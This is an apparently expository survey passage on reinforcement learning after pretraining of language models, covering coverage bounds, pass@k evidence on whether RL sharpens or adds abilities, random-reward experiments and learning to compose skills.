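The coverage coefficient is roughly the number of answers someone must draw from the base model to get a high-reward one. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the base model gives the only correct answer a probability of 0.001. The ideal policy gives it a probability of 0.957, so the coefficient is 957. If the base probability is one in a million, the ideal policy raises it to only 2.2%, because the penalty for a larger change would outweigh the extra reward, and the coefficient is about 21,600. The coefficient can never exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$,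 where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. That limit is about 22,000 in this example.

The main lower bound applies to $T_{\text{comp}}$, the number of answers an algorithm has to generate during training:

$$T_{\text{comp}}\;\gtrsim\;\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^*),\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

Poor coverage therefore increases computation, but it need not increase the number of answers that someone has to score. In ordinary RL the two rise together, because the algorithm scores everything it samples. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm draws many pairs of answers from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored. The number of rewards stays moderate however poor the coverage is, while the number of generated answers grows with the coverage coefficient. This saves work when each score takes an expert's time or a long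 proof check, but the model still has to produce the good answer at some point.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer. An algorithm can keep drawing from the base model until that answer appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws, or it can search for parameter settings under which the model would produce the answer, but that search grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The bound holds even if the algorithm may sample from any model in the class it is training. The only other way around it is to request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) summarises the result as a choice between a base model that already covers the good answer and brute-force search.

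### The coverage profile

The coefficient depends on the single worst ratio, so one hopeless prompt makes it enormous even if the model does well everywhere else. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that is less sensitive to extremes. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of answers in the training data, which they assume includes good answers reasonably often. The coverage profile at scale $N$ is

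$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_0)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of the data's answers to which the model gives a probability at least $N$ times lower than the data does, so a smaller value means better coverage. Suppose the data for the two example models always contain the correct answer. At $N=100$, the profile is 0 for Model A and 20% for Model B. At $N=5$, it is 100% for Model A and still 20% for Model B. Which model has better coverage therefore depends on how many attempts a developer can make.

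The scale $N$ corresponds to a sampling budget. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) restate the relevant theorem: if the profile at scale $N$ is at most one half, then $2N\log(1/\varepsilon)$ attempts are enough for the best one to earn, on average, a reward within $\text{Cov}_N+\varepsilon$ of what the data's own answers earn. For $N=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 920 attempts. In the worst case, roughly this many attempts are also necessary.

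Two models with equal loss can differ in coverage. Let $X$ be the logarithm of the ratio in the definition. The KL divergence, which is the part of the loss that better training could remove, is the average of $X$, while the coverage profile is the probability that $X$ is at least $\log N$. For Model A, $X$ is 2.3 on every problem. For Model B, it is 0 on 80% of problems and 11.5 on the rest, which also averages 2.3. A low loss does guarantee some coverage, since $\text{Cov}_N$ is at most the KL divergence divided by $\log(N/e)$. But with a divergence of 2.3 and $N=100$, this guarantees only that the profile is below 64%.

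A model can also have good coverage and a very high loss. Suppose one answer appears in 1 of every 10,000 training examples, and a very simple model copies the frequencies in a sample of 1,000. The sample has a 90% chance of not containing the answer, and the model then gives that answer a probability of zero. This makes the KL divergence infinite, although the model has missed only 0.01% of the data. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that training on the next-token loss can improve coverage faster than it improves the loss, especially for long answers. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did.

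Nobody can compute the profile directly for a real model, because the true distribution $\pi_D$ is unknown, so researchers use pass@k at large $k$ as a stand-in. The theorem is about sampling many answers and keeping the best, so a separate proof is needed to establish whether RL methods such as GRPO need coverage in the same sense.

### The cost of policy gradient

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, give a proof for a simplified setting. Each prompt has one correct answer of $L$ tokens, with $V$ choices for each token, and only the exact answer earns a reward. The model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. The proof assumes that some weight vector of length one scores every correct next token above its rivals by at least a margin $\gamma$.

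Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least $\alpha$. A version of policy gradient can raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with a number of scored attempts of about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bracket is 120 when $\alpha=0.01$ and 10,020 when $\alpha=0.0001$. This is the same dependence on $1/p$ as in the two-answer model, now for a model that shares its weights across many prompts. The algorithm tries the current model first on each prompt. If that attempt fails, it draws further answers, each with equal chance from the base model or uniformly at random, until one is correct or it reaches a limit.

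For a whole set of prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu replace $\alpha$ with the likelihood quantile. If the prompts are ranked from lowest to highest by the probability that the base model gives to the correct answer, the quantile is the probability a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way up the ranking, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error rate. For an error rate of 5%, the quantile is 0.1 for Model A and 0.00001 for Model B, so $1/\alpha$ is 10 for Model A and 100,000 for Model B. If an error rate of 25% is acceptable, Model B needs no RL.

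When the base model is no better than random guessing on the prompts that matter, $1/\alpha$ becomes $V^L$, the number of possible answers, which grows exponentially with answer length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that relies on outcome rewards can do much better. More efficient supervised training doesn't avoid this either, because with fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, no training method can guarantee a quantile above $V^{-L}$. With many more examples, supervised training reaches an error rate of about $\varepsilon$ by itself, which leaves little for RL to add.

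Process rewards remove the exponential dependence on answer length. A six-token answer with ten choices for each token has a million possibilities, so random guessing takes a million attempts on average. If a checker reports after each token whether the answer is correct so far, guessing takes about ten tries per token, or sixty in total. For twelve tokens, guessing takes a trillion attempts without the checker and about 120 tries with it. In the general theorem, the worst-case term falls from $V^L$ to $L\times V$, where $V$ is the number of choices per token and $L$ is the number of tokens.

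Feedback on each token also reduces the sampling needed to get a correct answer from the base model. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 produces a fully correct 128-token answer only about once in 720,000 attempts. If each token is checked and resampled until it is correct, the model needs to sample only about 142 tokens on average to complete the answer.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the theory on an artificial task with 128-token answers and 32 choices per token. After supervised training, the model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion on 4 of 32 representative prompts. RL with outcome rewards ran for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 1,024, or about four million attempts, and the probability stayed near zero on all four prompts. Process rewards raised the average probability on those prompts. A comparison of Qwen3-8B before and after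 post-training is less informative because 64 samples per problem cannot rule out success rates below about 4.6%. Both versions had an estimated quantile of zero on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

### What the assumptions leave out

Real tasks differ from this model in ways that can make RL easier. A proof or a program usually has many correct versions, so $\alpha$ should be their combined probability, which may be much higher than that of any single version. Training a full network also changes its features, although Foster and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often behaves roughly as if the features were fixed.

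The result for process rewards, however, assumes a checker that judges every partial answer correctly. When only one answer is correct, this checker in effect reveals that answer one token at a time. How to learn a reliable checker efficiently is still an open question.

The largest gap in what has been proved concerns transfer between problems. The lower bounds show that some sets of problems are exponentially hard, but not that mathematics or programming problems are. In the hard sets, success on easy prompts does too little to improve success on difficult ones. With enough transfer, the success rate on a difficult prompt could rise before the model had ever solved it.

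*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses when this happens. If difficulty rises in small steps, progress at one level raises success at the next above chance, and training moves steadily up the levels. If the steps are large, learning stalls for long periods between them. A graph-search experiment in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) fits this account. A model that could not solve the hard version of the task learned it by RL once the training data included problems of varying difficulty. Very easy problems were not enough; the useful ones were solvable but required behaviour that carried over to the hard version.

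Adding easy problems does not always help a model learn hard ones. In *POPE* (2026), mixing easy and hard problems sped up early progress on the hard set, but pass@32 then levelled off lower than with hard problems alone. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), RL improved results on 60 hard training problems for which it had sampled a success, but not on the other 293 or on a separate test set. Finishing the answer, which is rewarded on every prompt, did spread beyond those 60 problems.

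These results are compatible if RL transfers a habit that works on many problems more readily than it transfers the solution to one problem. In the puzzle game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, runs tended to learn the rare right action everywhere or not at all, which would make sense if one habit worked for every problem in the game. A difficult derivation may share no such habit with easier problems. Even where transfer works, training can begin only if the base model sometimes solves the easier problems.

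## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

RL can more than double a model's accuracy on a mathematics test. Many researchers put such gains down to sharpening, in which RL makes answers the base model already produces more frequent and adds no new ones. The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. Pass@k at large $k$ shows which problems a model can solve at all.
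2. At large $k$, base models match or beat their own RL-trained versions.
3. RL therefore does not enable a model to solve anything it could not solve before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for it.

### Where the base model overtakes

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RL versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they mostly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus one Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on the small competition sets and usually 128 on the larger benchmarks.

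With one attempt per problem, the RL models solved more problems than the base models. The base models caught up as the number of attempts per problem, $k$, grew, and overtook the RL models once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at $k=128$. Results on programming and image questions followed the same pattern.

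They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

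RL could enable a model to solve some new problems and still lower its average if the model lost more problems than it gained, so Yue and colleagues compared the solved problems one by one. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one stretch of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 problems and the RL version solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers scored higher than its base model at every $k$.

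The crossover still appears with newer models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

### What pass@k can and cannot measure

Pass@1024 mostly tests whether a model's success rate on a problem is above or below roughly one in a thousand, not whether the model can solve the problem at all. With 1,024 attempts, a problem with a success rate of 0.01% has a 10% chance of counting as solved, compared with 64% at 0.1% and over 99.9% at 1%. If RL raises a rate from 1% to 90%, the score barely changes. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would succeed with a large enough $k$, and they limit their claim to numbers of attempts that someone could realistically run.

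Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. They then read the working on the hardest of the 18 that remained. The base model had solved seven problems with an accuracy below 5%, and at least one solution was sound for five of the six they could judge. The RL model had solved six such problems, four of them with sound working. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the base model had sound working for 24 of 25 and the RL model for 23 of 25. Guessing thus inflates both models' scores, but it does not seem to produce the crossover. The crossover also appears in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the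 unit tests.

Graders can also mark a correct answer wrong because of how it is presented. A mathematics verifier typically reads the final answer from a box, and a base model may put it somewhere else. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted an answer as correct if any boxed expression in the response matched the solution. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark they used. Some of the accuracy that RL adds under a stricter grader therefore comes from learning to present answers in the expected format.

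Sampling noise matters most when researchers count individual problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average. It has a 37% chance of failing every attempt in one batch of 256, and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a second batch. If the first batch comes from the base model and the second from the RL model, the problem can look newly solved even though both models solve it at the same rate.

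### Finishing, reliability and reach

Models also answer under a token limit, and one that runs out before answering scores zero. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang measured how much of RL's benefit comes from finishing within the limit. The study covers 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Yang sampled eight answers per problem from each RL model and its starting model, under the same token limits.

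Accuracy is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are correct, so a change in accuracy splits into two parts:

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy}=\underbrace{\Delta\,\text{finished}\times\text{correct}_{\text{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{\text{finished}_{\text{base}}\times\Delta\,\text{correct}}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, while its RL version finishes 90% and gets 72% of those right. Overall accuracy rises from 42% to 64.8%. Finishing more attempts accounts for 21.6 points of the gain (0.30 × 0.72), and getting more of the finished attempts right accounts for 1.2 points (0.60 × 0.02). A reader who saw only the two overall accuracies might conclude that the model had become much better at reasoning.

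The third part, reach, covers problems that the base model answered wrongly in all eight attempts without running out of tokens. Yang adds up the RL model's scores on these problems and subtracts the base model's scores on problems where the RL model failed in the same way. The subtraction is needed because a model can fail all eight attempts by chance at a problem it sometimes solves. With a success rate of 20%, this happens 17% of the time.

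When answers were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in accuracy from RL on physics and mathematics problems came from whether models finished their answers within the limit. Base models could recover much of this change without training if they had more tokens. Yang gave base models 64,000 tokens for the problems that RL had helped models finish within 4,000. Their accuracy rose from 44% to 80%, above the 68% that the RL models reached with 4,000 tokens.

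A fairer comparison uses the token limit each RL model was trained with. At that limit, RL raised average physics accuracy by 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. The source of the gain depended on whether the starting model could finish within the limit. For four of the 20 RL models, the starting model often ran out of tokens, and RL added 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. For the other 16, the starting model nearly always finished, and RL added 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from reliability. The reliability figure for the four is probably too low, because the problems a model newly finishes tend to be hard. On problems that both versions finish, the gain was 2.1 points.

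Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets, and most of the apparent new solutions turned out not to be new. Yang checked 144 cases in which an RL model had solved a physics problem and its base model had failed all eight times. In 121 of these cases, the base models got 56 more attempts at each problem and solved 87. In another 22, the difference disappeared when both models generated new answers, and in nine the answers differed only in form. That left three cases, and reading the 23 cases that had not been retried turned up two more, so five of the 144 were real new solutions.

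Yang studied gains in reliability on 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the RL model solved more often. A language model compared correct and incorrect solutions and identified 26 decisive steps. All 26 also appeared in the base model's own answers. In 17 cases, the base model had written the step in a failed attempt but had not carried it through.

These results support the sharpening view for models of this kind, with two reservations. The starting models had already learned from stronger reasoning models, so RL may have had less to add. Also, a problem counts towards reach only if the base model finished all eight attempts. Between a tenth and a third of the accuracy gain came from problems the base model never solved and sometimes left unfinished, and under Yang's definition that gain counts as finishing and reliability rather than reach.

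### Problems gained and problems lost

Base models do not always have a higher pass@$k$ than RL-trained models at large $k$. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, all six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the MATH500 benchmark, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. On the 821 new competition problems, three of the six were slightly ahead of the base model. These differences amount to six problems at most, so they are not evidence of new ability. But they suggest that RL at first leaves pass@256 roughly unchanged, and that the clear decline comes with longer training.

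Liu, Diao and colleagues, however, reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expanded the set of problems a model could solve, mainly on tasks where the base model had done poorly. Yang's tests of the successor model, ProRL v2, partly support this. Its whole gain on physics came from finishing answers within the 8,000-token limit used in its training, but it also produced two of the five real new solutions. If the base model's unfinished failures count as unsolved problems, ProRL v2's reach rises to 6.7 points, while no other model checked this way exceeds two. Long training does not guarantee such reach, since the number of training steps barely correlated with reach across models. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter run, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing.

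Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set and tracked which of 976 problems from three other benchmarks it could solve, with 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 711 of them at least once. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems the base model had never solved, but it failed every attempt at 152 that the base model had solved.

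| Evidence required | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 correct attempt in 256 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

The table counts correct attempts by the trained model for gains and by the base model for losses. If training had changed no success rates, chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses is real. The gains are harder to judge because more than half rest on a single correct attempt. If both models had the same success rate on a problem and made equally many attempts, the probability that all the successes would come from the trained model is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. Even the three best-supported gains could include a coincidence, because the researchers searched hundreds of problems to find them.

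Chen, Zheng and colleagues also point out that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two consecutive checkpoints, which they consider hard to explain by one lucky sample. But the base model could have failed those problems by chance. If the success rate on a problem stayed at one in 256 throughout training, the problem would still be solved at any two given checkpoints 40% of the time.

They attribute the losses to the fact that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight training attempts succeeds, the success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, and this effect spreads to other problems because they share the same parameters. Between the fifth and the twentieth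 pass, average pass@1 on the two larger benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To test the explanation, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO ignores such groups, but these runs used a fixed reward of −1 for each wrong answer, which makes those answers less likely without showing the model a correct one. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. They then developed a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, and it matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. On MATH-500, its pass@1 was 75.6%, compared with 77.5% for GRPO and 64.5% for the base model, and its pass@256 was 96.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO. The usual loss of coverage therefore comes largely from how training distributes its updates, and developers can avoid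 most of it if they accept slightly lower accuracy at pass@1.

### Coverage on tasks outside the training data

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of the change also depends on the task. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem. The tests included CodeContests (programming), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and BoxNet (a planning puzzle).

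| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1, before → after | Qwen pass@1024, before → after | Gemma pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% | 97.0% → 97.5% |
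| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Many of these changes are small. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so a change of 6.7 points is two problems. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice with four options, and a random guesser would get 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts. Pass@1024 on that benchmark is therefore almost useless as a measure of scientific ability. Qwen's score there probably fell slightly because it now keeps choosing the same wrong option on a few questions.

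The BoxNet result is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. Both models had low coverage on the puzzle before training, and both improved substantially although they had trained only on mathematics. With 5,000 programming problems added to its training, Qwen reached a pass@1024 of 67% on BoxNet. Gemma's pass@1024 almost doubled even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. It became less reliable on the few puzzles it could already solve but began to solve others occasionally. Sharpening on the test problems themselves would have raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024.

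Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's reasoning before and after RL, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. A language model grouped the answers by their basic method of solution, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. On one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's 16 answers used binary search.

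Sixteen answers from the base model are too few to show that a method is new. If the base model uses a method 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of not using it in any of 16 answers. Binary search was not new to Qwen, which used it on other questions, but RL changed how likely the model was to choose it for this one.

Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model around this observation, in which a policy picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and the change carries over to other problems with similar features. The trained model stops solving test problems that need a strategy training has suppressed, while pass@N rises on problems that need a rare strategy training has made common. Coverage can therefore grow or shrink while the library stays the same, so a higher pass@1024 does not by itself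 refute sharpening. It does refute the narrower claim that, at any practical number of attempts, a trained model solves only problems its base model also solves.

### Random and wrong rewards

If RL mainly brings out what a model can already do, even a poor reward might improve its performance. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math models became better at mathematics when rewards were random, and even when they favoured wrong answers. Training also made the models reason in program code more often. Since a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, the improvement must have come from abilities the models already had. Other model families did not show consistent gains.

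It is odd that random rewards have any systematic effect. When the reward $r$ is independent of the answer, the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi]=\mathbb{E}\,[r-b]\;\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla\log\pi]=0$$

because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. A common answer receives more lucky rewards than a rare one, but also more unlucky ones. Any consistent drift has to come from chance differences that build up over many updates, or from the details of the algorithm. Clipping is one candidate. With the usual limit of 20% per batch, a token with a probability of 1% stops rising at 1.2%, while a token at 90% never meets the upper limit. That would favour whatever the model already does most.

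Clay and colleagues proposed that the result depends on the range of training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards between 0 and 1, on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied conversations. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose with the mathematics prompts. With the conversations, it barely improved on one benchmark and fell on the other. The model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, stayed low with the mathematics prompts and rose sharply with the conversations.

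The test was repeated with OLMo 3, whose scores do not rise under random rewards. When the fine-tuned version was trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed after about 400 steps. When it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, its general knowledge and instruction following scores stayed within about three points of their starting values, but its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%.

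Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce a model's existing habits, which helps if those habits are good. The experiments support the link between narrow prompts and local effects. They fit the rest of the explanation less well, because a model that already answers 86% of GSM8K correctly should benefit from having its habits reinforced. The two prompt sets differ in size as well as subject, so the model saw each prompt in the narrow set far more often.

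These experiments mean that a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned from its reward. A run with random rewards on the same prompts would give a baseline. Qwen can improve without useful feedback, but such feedback may still add to the gain, and most other models need it to improve.

### What "beyond the base model" can mean

Under the strictest definition, an ability is new only if the base model could never have shown it. No training method adds abilities in this sense, because the base model already gives every answer some probability. This definition therefore cannot distinguish between RL and learning from a stronger model.

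A more useful standard is whether the base model could reach the answer within a given number of attempts. Suppose RL raises a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in 50. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.1% to 87%, so the ability is effectively new to a user limited to that many. Over a million attempts, both models would almost certainly succeed. By this standard, RL sometimes gives a model abilities its base lacked, as on BoxNet and in a few of ProRL v2's physics solutions. Such gains are small on most benchmarks, and the losses often outweigh them. Outside help may make the gains easier to achieve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little guidance from a teacher on problems the model never solved raised pass@256 more consistently than plain RL did.

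Most of the measured benefit of RL concerns answers that the base model could already reach but did not give reliably. Just by making familiar steps reliable, RL could turn a long task that the model almost never completes into one it usually completes. For example, if a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

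## Combining known skills into new ones

The strongest case for RL creating an ability comes from tasks where a model can already do each part but almost never completes the whole. If an outcome reward can teach the model to combine the parts, the model learns to do something its base version could not do in any practical number of attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an artificial task to test this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

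### Learning f and g, then f(g(x))

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what they did. One function removes adjacent duplicate letters, which turns "tihess" into "tihes". Another appends the reversed string to the original. Applying them to "tihess" in that order gives "tihessehit", while the opposite order gives "tihesehit". A model therefore has to know what each function does and apply nested functions in the right order.

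In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the functions one at a time. Given a function's code and a string, it predicted the output, then trained on its correct answers with the code removed from the prompt, so it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, the prompts never included the code. RL rewarded the model for producing the right final string, with 16 attempts at each problem. The test problems used a different set of functions from the training problems.

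| Second-stage training | Test: two functions | Test: three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also helped with nesting deeper than any in the training problems. Accuracy on four-function problems rose from about 1% to 15%.

Training with RL on two-function problems can make a model much better at longer ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model applies each function correctly 90% of the time but passes the result on to the next function only 5% of the time. It solves about 4% of two-function problems (0.9² × 0.05), which is often enough for RL to work. A five-function problem requires passing on four results, so the model solves it about once in 270,000 attempts. If RL on two-function problems raises the rate of passing on results from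 5% to 90%, the model solves 39% of five-function problems, although it has never trained on one.

The pass@k results fit this account. On five-function problems, the RL model led the first-stage model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Sharpening alone would make the lead shrink with more attempts, and the lead did shrink on one- and two-function problems.

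The calculation treats every hand-over alike, but real models handle some better than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. During RL, models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, lopsided ones, and they stayed unreliable on expressions that nest to the right.

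Learning to combine skills on one task can also help a model on another. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of Countdown by supervised training, and it then solved 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on nested string functions, with no further Countdown practice, raised this to 35%, while RL on single string functions raised it only to 20%. A model with the string training but no Countdown training failed completely.

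RL changed the kinds of errors the model made. Before RL, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting and dealt with only one function, and over a third misread the structure. After RL on pairs, the model always attempted the combination, and most of its errors were slips within a single function. However, RL may have only restored an old habit. Llama must have seen many nested calls in program code, and the first stage, which consisted of about 116,000 answers with one function each, may have taught it to stop after one. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise the related objection that, in a large pretrained model, it is hard to separate learning to combine from amplifying combinations that pretraining already supported.

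### Practice on combinations

Training a model on individual skills is rarely enough to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably extend to problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for operations on data structures. RL on single insertions and deletions gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct little or no improvement on mixed sequences of them, whereas RL on the sequences improved performance on both the sequences and the single operations.

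It is less clear whether that practice has to be RL. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, rejection-sampling fine-tuning did far worse than RL on the same pairs, but it trained only on correct answers the model itself had produced. A study by He and colleagues avoided this limit by using a program to generate complete worked solutions for SFT. SFT then did well on problems of the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer ones, where RL held up better. Supervised examples can thus teach a model to combine skills, at least at the depth they demonstrate.

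### Parts without a whole

Having the parts does not guarantee that RL can join them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things before any RL:

- **Full-solution support** is how often the model produces a complete correct solution. Qu estimates it by pass@k at the largest affordable k, and checks some of the successes for sound reasoning.
- **Primitive coverage** is how well the model performs each part alone, when the tester supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. The score is that of the weakest part, so parts with success rates of 99%, 95% and 20% give a coverage of 20%.

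The two measures define three regimes. If both are high, the task is in the amplification regime, where RL mainly makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. If the model can do the parts but rarely completes the whole, the task is composition-limited, and RL may raise pass@k substantially if some attempts succeed. If both measures are low, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs supervised training on the missing parts first. If the model completes the whole but fails the parts, it has most likely found another method, or the tester has listed the wrong parts.

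To find the source of the difficulty, Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. A large improvement suggests that the model has trouble combining the steps, but this is weak evidence by itself because the task is easier anyway with fewer steps left. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the task in 35% of attempts, and in 73% if it is given the first seven steps. Qu therefore recommends comparing different kinds of help, such as naming the next operation or giving only the current result.

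Qu tested the framework on five-digit strings with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Three small models received different supervised training and then the same GRPO training, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL.

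| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

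After training on F and G but not on combinations of them, all three models performed both operations almost perfectly. The two Qwen models still learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. Gemma had also scored zero on the test problems before RL, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly one success in 20,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would usually contain no success, so the zero didn't show that Gemma was unable to solve such problems.

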